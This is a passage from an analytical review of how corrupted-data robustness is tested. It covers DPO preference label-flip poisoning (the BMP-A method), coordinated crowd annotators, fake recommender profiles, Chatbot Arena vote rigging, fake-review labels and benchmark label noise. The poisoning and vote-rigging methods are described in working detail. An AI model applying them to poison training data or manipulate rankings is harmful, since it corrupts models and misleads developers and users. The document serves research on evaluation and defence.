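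Let v be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. With DPO's penalty weight set to 1, the pair contributes −(1 − p)v to the gradient. If the attacker flips the preference, the pair contributes pv instead. The flip changes the gradient by v whatever the model's current weights are, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins.

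The attacker picks a target model and computes the gradient of the clean loss there. If the v's of the chosen flips sum to the negative of this gradient, the total gradient at the target is zero and training will end there. Finding the best set of flips is computationally intractable in general, so Yang and colleagues propose a greedy method, BMP-A. It flips the pair whose v is most closely aligned with what is still needed to reach that sum, subtracts that v, and repeats until the budget runs out.

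In their first tests, they drew a small set of flips at random, used the gradient shift these flips would cause as the target, and checked whether the algorithm could find the flips again. In one test it found all seven flipped pairs among the 50. This shows that the search works, but because the flips were random, the tests do not show that targeted flips do more damage than random ones.

Later in the year, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) compared three ways of choosing which training pairs to flip, with the same number of pairs flipped each time. Each attack flipped 48,000 of 160,000 pairs (30%) from a dataset of Reddit responses. The pairs were chosen at random, by largest v, or with BMP-A. The target for BMP-A was a model moved as far from the starting point as clean training would move it, but in the opposite direction.

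The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained model and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, computed from the probabilities the two models give to 100 candidate responses. It is 0 when those probabilities are the same. rDPO corrects for random flips at a known rate. Trimming removes the 48,000 pairs with the largest v. WDPO, which is meant for data that differ from the conditions of use, penalises movement away from the starting model.

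| Method | No attack | Random flips | Largest v | BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

For ordinary DPO, the divergence was seven times as large with BMP-A as with random flips. For small changes, divergence grows with the square of the distance, so this corresponds to a shift about 2.7 times as large. Divergence measures how far the model's preferences have moved, not how good its responses are.

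The rDPO results are this section's clearest evidence that tests with random corruption can mislead. Of the methods tested, rDPO did best against random flips and worst against BMP-A, where it ended up much further from the clean model than DPO with no defence. This happened because rDPO scales up the training signal to compensate for flipped labels. When 30% of labels are flipped at random, the flipped pairs cancel some of the others and leave 40% of the original signal at the start of training, so rDPO multiplies it by 2.5. When an attacker chooses the flips, much of the remaining signal points towards the attacker's target, and rDPO amplifies that too.

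Trimming did best in the test where attacker and defender used the same score. Both ranked pairs by the size of v, so the defence removed exactly the pairs that the attacker had flipped. This is the same circularity as in the preference-flip experiments described earlier, where the generator and the defence shared a model. Against BMP-A, which also takes direction into account, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly more harm than good.

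WDPO came closest to the clean model under BMP-A, but it was almost as far from that model with no attack. It was stable because it learned less from the data in every condition. A developer facing only random flips would have done better with ordinary DPO.

These experiments used a model with 384 trainable weights on top of a frozen text encoder. In a full language model, the effect of a flip changes during training, so an attacker cannot calculate it just once. The attacker also needs to know the features and the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% budget as a severe stress test, not an estimate of what real attackers do.

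### What the worst attack establishes

The damage from the worst attack tried is a lower bound on the most damage possible within the same budget. This is one of the few firm conclusions that injected corruption can support, because it needs no assumption about how attackers behave. Applying the bound to new emails introduces some sampling error. Sever's 7.34% is 76 mistakes on 1,035 emails, and the largest of many results tends to be partly inflated by chance.

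The stronger the attack, the closer the bound is to the true worst case, and all of these attacks could be stronger. The ridge-regression attack makes a model predict zero, but in the three-point example a slope of −2 would produce squared errors four times as large as a slope of 0. Fang and colleagues call their solution for Krum suboptimal. It finds the distance by repeated halving, so it may stop well short of the greatest distance that would work. BMP-A ranks pairs by the absolute value of their alignment with the goal, so it can select a flip that pushes in the wrong direction. When Yang and colleagues tested smaller budgets, they kept the same distant target, and flipping 5% of pairs left about two thirds of the required gradient uncancelled. An attacker with that budget might do more harm by aiming for a closer target.

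A large lower bound, such as rDPO's 1.079, establishes a weakness, but a small one may mean either that the defence is good or that the attack was poor. WDPO's 0.103 is ambiguous in this way because the attacker computed the flips to mislead ordinary DPO and never adjusted them to WDPO.

For the same reason, two lower bounds do not strictly rank two methods. An attacker with 41 emails can drive the error of the alternatives to Sever to at least 13.43%. The corresponding figure for Sever is at least 7.34%, but an untried attack might push it past 13.43%. To conclude that Sever is safer, we have to assume that the search for attacks was about as thorough against Sever as against the others. It was probably less thorough against Sever, because the attack algorithm was designed to defeat older filters. Only a proof that covers every attack of a given size can put an upper bound on the error,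 and a later section discusses such proofs.

### Attackers who do not optimise

Someone might object that real attackers don't compute their attacks. A person who resents a company and clicks the wrong answer a few hundred times has no access to gradients, and a developer may only need a method that handles careless or spiteful users. If so, computed attacks exaggerate the danger and could lead developers to choose overly cautious methods.

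The usual reply is that a defence should not depend on its attackers being incompetent. An attacker acts after the defence is in place and can change tactics if the first attempt fails. Attackers may also need less skill than it seems, since one person can work out an attack and others can reuse it. Diakonikolas and colleagues, for example, published their code. In the 50-pair test, BMP-A chose its flips in about a seventh of a millisecond. Fang and colleagues' attacker did most of the possible damage to Krum without seeing any honest client's data, although with the trimmed mean this lack of knowledge roughly halved the added error.

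I do not think the reply justifies every use of computed attacks, however. It justifies testing against them before calling a method robust to attack. It does not show that their results predict how much damage a typical attacker will do, or which method to deploy when protection has drawbacks. With WDPO, a developer accepts those drawbacks on every training run, whether or not anyone attacks.

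## Simulated malicious users and datasets of real ones

To estimate how much harm a typical attacker would do, an experimenter has to model people. Someone attacking a recommender or a labelling project usually works through one or more accounts, each producing many records with the same purpose. Experimenters therefore often corrupt users instead of individual records. They take over some accounts in a real dataset, or add new ones, and script how those accounts answer, rate or vote.

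### Annotators who coordinate

The simplest hostile annotator always gives the wrong answer. On a question with two possible answers, this may do little harm, because an annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. The standard model of crowdsourced labels, which Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979, gives each annotator a separate transition matrix, called a confusion matrix, and assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Once a method has learned the matrix of an annotator who is always wrong, it can reverse that annotator's answers.

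Annotators who coordinate violate the independence assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) simulates two types of such annotators. In both cases, the experimenter picks a share of the items at random, and all the adversaries give the same wrong answer to each chosen item. Type A adversaries answer all the remaining items correctly, while Type B adversaries try to look honest by answering them with human-like errors, each according to their own confusion matrix.

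On a synthetic dataset with 60 annotators and three classes, Type A adversaries lied about half of the items. As their number grew, the accuracy of the Dawid–Skene method quickly fell to 50%, while that of majority voting declined more slowly. A method that copied the adversaries' answers would score exactly 50%, and Dawid–Skene probably came close to doing this. Type A adversaries always agree with one another, and because Dawid–Skene rules out coordination, it can fit this agreement only by treating them as nearly perfect annotators.

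Traganitis and Giannakis's defence looks for this kind of agreement. Suppose honest annotators are right 80% of the time and split their errors evenly between the two wrong classes. Two of them will agree on 66% of items. Two Type B adversaries who are equally accurate when not lying, and who lie on half of the items, will agree on 83%. An adversary and an honest annotator will agree on only 38%. If the adversaries lie on just 5% of items, two adversaries will agree on 68%, and an adversary and an honest annotator on 63%. Both figures are hard to tell from 66%, because any two annotators in the synthetic dataset have about 200 items in common, and chance typically moves their agreement by about 3 points. Consistent with this, the defence detected Type B adversaries well in the experiments when they lied often, but put everyone in a single group when they lied rarely.

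The researchers then replaced randomly chosen annotators in six real datasets with adversaries. Type A adversaries lied about 90% of items and Type B adversaries about 50%. The new defence usually beat the alternatives, but coordination is easiest to detect when adversaries lie this often. An attacker who cared about only a few dozen items would have no reason to lie about the rest.

The adversaries also labelled far more items than most of the people they replaced. Each labelled about 30% of the items, which comes to 1,500 labels in a dataset of 5,000 sentences where the average real annotator supplied 137. If 10% of the annotators in this dataset are adversaries, they supply about 55% of the labels. A typical sentence then receives six coordinated answers and five honest ones, so majority voting is unlikely to recover the correct label.

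### Fake profiles

Researchers who study recommenders often invent whole accounts. In an attack meant to promote a film, each fake profile gives that film five stars and rates other films, known as fillers, so that the account looks used. In a random attack, the filler ratings scatter around the average rating for the whole site. In an average attack, each filler rating is close to that film's own average. In a learned attack, a program chooses the ratings, either to do as much damage as possible to a particular recommender or to imitate genuine profiles.

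An average attack requires more knowledge than a random one because the attacker must know each film's average rating, though many sites display it. This knowledge helps against the many recommenders that predict a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes. A profile that likes the films most people like resembles many users, so it influences what they see more than a profile with random fillers, which resembles hardly anyone.

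These scripts describe what an attacker could do, and experimenters can write them without having seen a fake account. Random profiles are probably cruder than a professional attacker's, and profiles from a program trained to imitate genuine users may be subtler than those of most real attackers. A defence that catches the random profiles but misses the imitations could therefore catch almost any proportion of real attackers.

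### Votes added to a real log

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings with the same formula that reward models use for preference pairs. In early 2025, two teams published simulations in which they added false votes to a log of about 1.7 million real ones. Neither team interfered with the live site.

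*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates an attacker who wants to move one model up or down the ranking. The attacker first has to work out which models wrote the anonymous answers. With suitable prompts, a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise most of the tested models with over 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for or against the target model whenever it seems to appear, and otherwise abstains. The table gives some of the results for models near the top and bottom of the ranking.

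| Change in rank | Votes | Matches the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

According to the paper's text, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. This holds for six of the eight one-place moves among the top five models, but the other two took 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

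The number of matches is a better measure of the attacker's work than the number of votes. With 129 models and two in each match, any one model appears in about 1.6% of matches, so the attacker has to start more than 60 matches for each useful vote. The published vote counts may also be too low. The simulation assumes that the classifier wrongly reports the target 5% of the time, so false alarms should outnumber real appearances. But most of the counts are close to 1.6% of matches, which suggests they leave out votes cast on false alarms.

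Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a way to also use matches that don't include the target model, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The site fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two models can affect the rank of a third. For example, if model B is one place above the target, a false vote for model C over B lowers B's rating. Their attacker identifies both models in every match and casts whichever vote helps the target most.

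The main simulations used 20,000 new matches for target models that started at about 92nd place. Voting only when the target appeared raised it by 4 places on average, and voting strategically in every match raised it by about 10. Strategic voting still gained 5 or 6 places when the target never appeared. According to the abstract, hundreds of votes are enough to improve a model's ranking, but these main results used 20,000. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to guess the models' identities. The average gain was then about 5 places for an attacker with access to the past votes and about 3 for one who knew only the public ratings.

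A change in rank is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how close the models are. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing only 0.003% of votes, without adding any false ones, can change the order of models. If two models are nearly tied, an attacker can swap them with very few false votes, and users would hardly notice the difference in quality. The same number of false votes might not change the rank of a model with a clear lead.

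The percentage of false votes can also mislead, because it depends on the total number of votes. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 10% adversarial or careless votes moved a model by up to five places. That percentage makes the ranking look far sturdier than the table does, since 3,127 votes are only 0.18% of 1.7 million. But Zhao and colleagues used a log of about 55,000 entries, so 10% would be roughly 5,500 votes, which is much closer to 3,127 than the percentages suggest.

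An attacker can even manipulate the ranking without casting a false vote. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out that the attacker can choose prompts from a category in which the favoured model does well. If a model is unusually good at writing poems, its supporters can ask for thousands of poems and honestly vote for the better one each time. An experimenter who measures corruption by the share of false labels would record 0% corruption for this attack.

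Whether a defence detects these attackers depends largely on how they are scripted to behave when the target is absent. The first team tested a detector that flags users whose votes differ from the usual pattern. It caught attackers who voted at random in matches without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking in those matches. Min and colleagues tested a similar detector on their strategic voter. When the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.

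None of this can be compared with a real attack, because Chatbot Arena's operators told the first team they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. If someone did manipulate it unnoticed, those votes are among the 1.7 million that both teams presumed clean.

### Real labels with scripted behaviour

Some datasets come with labels for suspicious users, and experimenters can use these labels to decide whom to corrupt. Wang and colleagues, whose recommender experiments appeared earlier, tested their detector on three datasets whose labels came from different sources. On MovieLens they selected the corrupted users themselves. On Amazon they used readers' votes on whether a review was helpful, counting users with more than 80% helpful votes as normal and those with less than 20% as corrupted. The Yelp data already had a label for each user.

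| | MovieLens | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Share labelled corrupted | 10% | 3.5% | 30.9% |
| Groups of users with similar tastes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average false responses per corrupted user | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| AUC after 200,000 rounds | 0.650 | 0.639 | 0.452 |
| AUC after 1,000,000 rounds | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.628 |

Here the AUC measures how well the detector ranks corrupted users above normal ones. The corrupted users on all three datasets followed the same script, reversing their responses in the first 20,000 rounds and then answering honestly. Even on Yelp, where the labels came from outside the experiment, the false responses were simulated. The last row therefore does not show that the detector works on invented attackers and mostly fails on real ones.

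To build the simulation, the researchers turned each user's real ratings into a list of 50 numbers describing that user's tastes, and the simulated user responded according to those tastes. The paper does not mention leaving out suspicious ratings. If the researchers kept them, a Yelp user who had been paid to give a bad restaurant five stars would enter the simulation as someone who sincerely liked it. The script would then make the simulated user lie by giving the restaurant a poor response, which may well have been the real user's honest opinion.

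Several other differences between the datasets could explain the lower score on Yelp. Its corrupted users gave only about 10 false responses each, half as many as on MovieLens, because the same 20,000 rounds were spread over twice as many users. The detector compares an estimate of each user's tastes with an estimate for the user's whole group, and flags the user if the two are far apart. With nearly a third of users corrupted, the group estimates are less reliable. Yelp also had more groups to tell apart.

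To separate these explanations from the effect of the labels, the researchers could keep the Yelp data and the script but corrupt a random 30.9% of users instead of the labelled ones. If the AUC stayed near 0.63, the labels would not explain the low score. If it rose to 0.85, something about the labelled users must make their lies harder to detect. To test the detector on real behaviour, the researchers would have to drop the script and use the ratings the labelled users actually gave, in their original order.

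The timing also limits what the AUC means. The first measurement came 180,000 rounds after the last false response, so every corrupted user was behaving honestly while the AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.85 on MovieLens. The detector was finding traces of earlier false responses as its other estimates improved. This could help an investigation but would come too late to protect the recommendations. On Yelp, the AUC was below 0.5 after 200,000 and 400,000 rounds, so the detector did no better than guessing for much of the run.

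Wang and colleagues observe that their detector's scores on Amazon and Yelp are similar to those of recent methods that analyse all the data at once. Those methods identify the labelled users from their actual reviews and ratings, whereas this detector looks for reversals that the experimenters inserted, so the similar scores do not show that it would be as good at finding real fraud. They also varied the length of the corrupted period on both datasets from 1,000 to 100,000 rounds, but they report only how much the recommendations worsened, so the effect on the detection scores is unclear.

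### Paid writers and filtered reviews

Research on fake reviews provides a more direct comparison, because researchers have applied the same approach to simulated fake reviews and real ones. In 2011, Ott and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write fake hotel reviews. A classifier based on wording distinguished these from genuine reviews with 89.6% accuracy, while people reached at most 61%. In 2013, Mukherjee and colleagues tried the approach on reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as fake, and the accuracy was only 67.8%, according to *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019).

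If half the reviews in each test were fake, guessing would score 50%, so the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The usual explanation is that hired workers do not write like real fraudsters. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (2016) makes the same criticism and adds that the hired workers' reviews come with no record of the reviewer's behavior on the site. *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features* (2020) cites Mukherjee and colleagues as advising against such forged datasets because accuracy is lower on real data.

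Hired workers might be easier to detect because they may never have seen the hotel and have little to lose if nobody believes them. A business that pays for a fake review wants it to stay online, and its owner can supply convincing details. The genuine reviews in such a test also come from a different source, so a classifier could score well by recognising the style of people doing a paid writing task, without learning anything about deception.

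*Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) describes an experiment designed to separate these effects. The researchers asked owners and non-owners of smartphones to write reviews, and collected Amazon reviews of the same phones from verified buyers. Comparing owners with non-owners shows how much a classifier can use differences in product experience, and comparing the study's owners with the Amazon buyers shows how much it can use differences in where the reviews were written. An experimenter who used a language model to write the fakes would need the same controls, because the model's reviews would also lack experience with the product and would have their own style.

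However, the drop from 89.6% to 67.8% does not have to mean that real fakes are harder to detect. It could also come from errors in Yelp's labels. Suppose the classifier was right about 89.6% of the Yelp reviews, but a share e of the labels were wrong at random. It would get credit when both it and the label were right, and also when both were wrong, so its measured accuracy would be

0.896(1 − e) + 0.104e.

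This equals 67.8% when e is about 27.5%. With that many wrong labels, a classifier that was just as good on Yelp as on the hired workers' reviews would appear much worse on Yelp. Both explanations may be partly right, and the published accuracies alone are not enough to separate them.

### What a filter's labels measure

A filter could plausibly have an error rate of 27.5%. *Modeling Review Spam* notes that Yelp also generally hides short or low-quality reviews, which are not necessarily fake. *Reviews in motion* (2022), which follows Yelp's decisions over time, reports that Yelp filters about a quarter of its reviews. It also cites estimates of the share of reviews that are fake, ranging from 2–6% across six platforms to 50–70%.

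These figures limit how accurate the filter can be. If 6% of Yelp's reviews are fake and the filter hides 25%, at least three quarters of the hidden reviews are genuine, so most of the "fake" labels are wrong. If 50% are fake, the filter misses at least half of them and mislabels them "genuine". If the true rate lies between the two estimates, the labels may contain errors of both kinds.

Yelp also acknowledges that it sometimes reclassifies reviews, but does not disclose how often. Two teams that download the same reviews a year apart may therefore get different labels. The Yelp data that Wang and colleagues used has the same weakness, although they describe its labels as true. The data comes from work by Rayana and Akoglu, who relied on Yelp's classifications, according to *Reviews in motion*.

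The helpfulness votes on Amazon are even further from a record of attacks, because they reflect what readers thought of a review. An honest reviewer who is rude or careless may get few helpful votes, and a skilled fraudster may get many because the reviews are convincing. The thresholds also leave out everyone between 20% and 80%, where the doubtful cases are likely to be.

Random label errors lower the scores of all detectors, but a filter's errors are not random, because it catches some kinds of attackers better than others. Suppose a site has 1,000 fake accounts, and its filter finds the 600 crude ones and misses the 400 subtle ones. A researcher then uses the filter's labels to compare two new detectors.

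| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude accounts found | 540 of 600 | 480 of 600 |
| Subtle accounts found | 80 of 400 | 240 of 400 |
| Detection rate according to the labels | 90% | 80% |
| Apparent false alarms among the subtle accounts | 80 | 240 |
| True detection rate | 62% | 72% |

Detector 2 is better at finding fake accounts, but the labels make it look worse because it finds fewer of the accounts that the filter found, and each subtle fake account it catches counts as a mistake. Unlike a test with injected corruption, this kind of test favors detectors that agree with the filter, especially those that rely on the same signals, such as how often an account posts.

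Some researchers have avoided relying on a platform's filter for labels by studying the people who buy and sell fake reviews. *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* used data from providers of fake reviews. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) collected reviews for thousands of Amazon products and trained a detector on actual fake reviews, whereas earlier work had relied on hired writers or filter labels. Labels from actual fake reviews are much better evidence of intent to deceive than a filter's, because they do not depend on whether the text or the account looked suspicious.

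A dataset built by observing where sellers recruit fake reviewers still covers only some of the sellers who use fake reviews. Sellers who recruit in places that researchers can observe may be less careful than sellers who ask friends or run their own accounts. Products that do not appear in the observed marketplaces may also have fake reviews, so the dataset's "genuine" labels are less certain than its "fake" labels.

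The Amazon detector relies mainly on the network that links products to reviewers. Sellers who buy reviews from the same marketplace draw on a limited pool of reviewers, so their products tend to share reviewers more often than they would by chance. The researchers argue that this pattern is more expensive to hide than suspicious wording, because a seller would have to find different reviewers rather than ask the same ones to write differently. The argument is plausible, but data on past fraud cannot settle it, because the sellers in the dataset bought their reviews before this detector existed and had no reason to pay to evade it.

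## What the experimenter knows and a defender does not

Researchers who corrupt a dataset know what it looked like beforehand, how much of it they changed, and which labels to trust when they score the results. Someone defending a real system usually knows none of these things. Even the researchers may know less than they think, because the original data may already contain errors.

### Errors that were there first

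Suppose a share η of the labels in a two-class dataset is wrong to begin with, and the experimenter flips each label with probability ε, whether or not it is right. A label ends up wrong if it was wrong and stayed as it was, with probability η(1 − ε), or if it was right and the experimenter flipped it, with probability (1 − η)ε. The combined error rate is

η + ε − 2ηε.

If a two-class dataset has 1,000 labels, 250 of them wrong, and an experimenter flips 200 at random, then on average 50 flips correct wrong labels and 150 make correct labels wrong. This leaves 350 wrong labels, or 35%. A chart of the results would show this as 20% corruption, and the point marked 0% would actually have 25% wrong labels. With more classes, fewer flips correct a label, because a wrong label can be changed to another wrong one. At the same rates, ten classes would give about 39% wrong labels.

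Existing errors also distort the count of how many false labels a method caught. In the two-class example, a perfect detector would flag all 350 wrong labels. Only 150 of these are among the 200 flips the experimenter recorded, because the other 50 flips corrected existing errors. Scored against those records, the detector would appear to miss a quarter of the corruption, and 57% of its alarms would appear false.

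The formula assumes that existing and injected errors are independent. In general, the combined error rate is η + ε − 2εc, where c is the share of flipped labels that were already wrong. Random flips make c equal to η. A generator that concentrates on confusing examples probably makes c larger, because people also tend to mislabel those examples. If half of the flipped labels were already wrong, the flips would correct as many labels as they corrupted, and the error rate would stay at 25%. An attacker who knew which labels were correct could flip only those and raise the error rate to 45%.

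People's errors tend to fall on the same examples. The three sets of single-worker labels for CIFAR-10 in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* were wrong slightly under 18% of the time on average. If the workers' mistakes were independent, all three labels would be right on about 56% of images, but they were all right on 60%.

How much this matters depends on the dataset. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the test sets and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 10.1% for QuickDraw's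 sketches. It was 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.9% for CIFAR-100 and 5.8% for ImageNet.

These are lower limits, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of the labels, which would bring the total for ImageNet close to 20%. In more than half of those cases, however, the image fitted two labels equally well, so the original label was incomplete rather than false.

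Treating CIFAR-10 as clean is nearly harmless. If its training labels are about as good as its test labels, injecting 20% errors gives a true error rate of about 20.4%. Assuming clean data is much worse for preference datasets such as HH-RLHF, whose original labels probably include many errors.

### Telling a method how much to discard

Many robust methods take the corruption fraction ε as an input. The Sever experiments, for example, used the true ε to decide how many points to remove. *Combating noisy labels by agreement* (2020) also assumes a known noise rate. It suggests inferring an unknown rate from validation data, but a defender may not have suitable validation data.

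In federated learning, assuming too few attackers is usually worse than assuming too many. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) proves that the error can be arbitrarily large if the server prepares for fewer hostile clients than there are. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are hostile and each sends the value 1,000, but a server using the trimmed mean discards only the 10 highest and 10 lowest values. Ten hostile values remain among the 80 that the server averages, and they add 125 to the average.

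If f̂ is too high, the server discards honest information. Chen and colleagues measure the damage as the squared error divided by the variance of the honest updates. They show that no rule designed to withstand f̂ hostile clients can guarantee a ratio below

f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

When 10 of 100 clients are hostile, this limit is 0.13 if the server prepares for 10, 0.29 if it prepares for 20 and 0.80 if it prepares for 40. The best rule they construct has a guarantee 84 times as large as the limit, so the formula shows how the worst case grows but not how large it is in practice.

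The trimmed mean can do this much damage even without an attacker. Suppose all 100 clients are honest, but 20 of them have unusual data and send the value 1 while the others send 0. The correct average is 0.2. A server that discards the 20 highest and 20 lowest values removes every 1 and gets 0, so the model learns nothing from the unusual clients. The squared error is 0.04 and the variance is 0.16, so their ratio is 0.25, which equals the limit in the formula.

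Preparing for too many attackers is much less harmful when honest values follow a bell curve. Discarding 40 values at each end instead of 20 would reduce the shift caused by the trimmed-mean attack described earlier from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.32.

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) finds the same pattern for two other rules and suggests preparing for the largest number of attackers the rule can withstand. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping the overestimate as small as possible. The first suggestion makes sense if attacks are likely and the clients' data are similar, and the second if attacks are rare and the data vary.

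For methods that correct labels, an overestimate can be the more dangerous mistake. rDPO, which corrects for random flips in preference data, in effect converts a recorded preference q into an estimate of the true one,

(q − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂),

where ε̂ is the assumed flip rate. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A and 10% of the labels are flipped, so q is 82%. With ε̂ at 10%, the formula recovers 90%. With ε̂ at 30%, it gives 130%, which no model can match, so training keeps pushing the scores of the two responses apart until something else stops it. In the opposite case, the true flip rate is 30% and the developer assumes 10%. The formula then gives 70%, and the model is too cautious but still prefers A.

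Filters that discard examples with a high loss can discard too few or too many. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, discarding 10% of the examples leaves at least 100 wrong labels, while discarding 30% removes at least 100 correct ones. Discarding the right number does not help much if the filter picks the wrong examples. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024), which studies images that can have several labels each, compares Co-teaching with an idealised version that discards exactly the mislabelled examples. Co-teaching did considerably better than ordinary training when the errors were simple, but only slightly better when they were complex.

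Some methods estimate how much data to discard during training. *Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header* (2026) reports that a fixed rate was suboptimal without prior knowledge of the noise. Its version of Co-teaching discards more examples from a batch when the two networks disagree more often. This removes ε from the inputs but adds a starting rate, a maximum rate and a multiplier, which the developer has to choose.

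### Clean labels for choosing a model

Developers also must choose settings such as the learning rate and decide when to stop training. They usually do this by comparing versions of a model on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test data. In weak supervision, where labels come from cheap sources such as keyword rules, *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) describes using a small validation set with clean labels as standard practice.

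In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how much depends on those clean labels. They compared ordinary training on weak labels with four robust methods, using eight English-language datasets. When they chose settings using clean validation data, every method was more accurate than the weak labels. When they used weakly labelled validation data instead, the methods barely beat the weak labels and did no better than with randomly chosen settings.

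They then trained directly on the clean labels alone. With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE, one of the best robust methods, still did better than direct training. With 10 to 20 per class, direct training caught up on most tasks that involved classifying texts or relations between words. For finding names in text, it needed 50 to 400 clean sentences to catch up, depending on the dataset. Some benchmarks provide far more clean data than this. AGNews, a collection of news articles, has 12,000 validation examples.

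Zhu and colleagues also let the robust methods train on the clean examples, but the methods still barely beat the simplest alternative, which was ordinary training on the weak labels followed by further training on the clean ones. With 50 clean examples per class (or 500 sentences in the name-finding tasks), using the weak labels at all improved results by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

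These experiments used language models already trained on a lot of English text, which makes a few clean examples unusually useful. Zhu and colleagues expect robust methods to help more in languages without such models.

Results were more encouraging when the labels came from crowd workers. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, tested 13 methods on 35 versions of five datasets labelled by people. They tried 50 settings for each method and chose among them using either true labels or the workers' labels. Choosing with the workers' labels worked almost as well as choosing with true labels, and much better than using default settings. None of the 15 earlier evaluations they reviewed had systematically chosen settings this way.

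The two studies probably disagree because the errors have different sources. A rule that labels every review containing "great" as positive makes the same mistake in the training and validation data, so a model that has learned the mistake scores well on both. Workers' mistakes vary more, and most of the 35 versions have several labels for at least some items, so a vote can correct some errors. Herde and colleagues also cite a proof that validation accuracy remains a reliable guide when errors depend only on the class and the true label is still the most common. Deliberate attacks are probably more like the keyword rule, because an attacker's false labels have a common purpose and a random split puts some of them in the validation set.

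The labels used to choose a model can also change which method looks best. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* reports test accuracy at the epoch (pass through the data) with the best test score, at the epoch with the best score on noisy validation data, and at the end of training. The table shows results for images of bowel tissue with 50% instance-dependent noise. T-Revision estimates a transition matrix, and SCE uses a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

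| Method | Best epoch on the test set | Epoch chosen on noisy data | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| T-Revision | 74.1% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| SCE | 90.4% | 90.4% | 56.2% |
| Co-teaching | 91.9% | 89.6% | 86.5% |
| DivideMix | 92.3% | 88.4% | 82.4% |

A different method leads in each column. The differences at the top of the first two columns are small enough to be chance, but SCE's 34-point fall by the end of training is too large for that. A developer could use SCE successfully by stopping training at the right time, and in this case noisy validation data were good enough to identify that time. They were not good enough for T-Revision, which is almost level with ordinary training in the first column but 13 points behind in the second.

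### Scoring on labels that may be wrong

If the test labels contain errors too, a model loses credit for some correct answers and gains it for some wrong ones. For two classes, let a be the model's true accuracy and η the error rate of the test labels. If the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η.

When η is 25%, a model that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 70% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 65%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap halves from 10 percentage points to 5, so an experimenter needs roughly four times as many test examples to detect it.

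Anyone who knows η can reverse the formula, but the result is sensitive to small errors in η. A measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 83% if η is 20%, 90% if η is 25%, and 100% if η is 30%.

Independence matters even more here, because models can learn and repeat mistakes in their training labels. Suppose Xu and colleagues had also flipped 30% of the test pairs in the preference-flip experiments described earlier, using the same rule as for the training pairs. A model that had learned the flips would score 100%, while a model that ranked every pair correctly would score 70%.

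Northcutt and colleagues found a milder version of this in ordinary benchmarks. Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but on the mislabelled images alone the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on those images under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, went from last to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

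They suggest that larger models learn more of the annotators' systematic mistakes. Their method of finding errors may also have contributed. They used a ResNet-50 to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, and an image entered this comparison only if workers agreed on a different label, usually the one the network had suggested. This favours models that make predictions similar to ResNet-50's, and ResNet-18 has a similar design.

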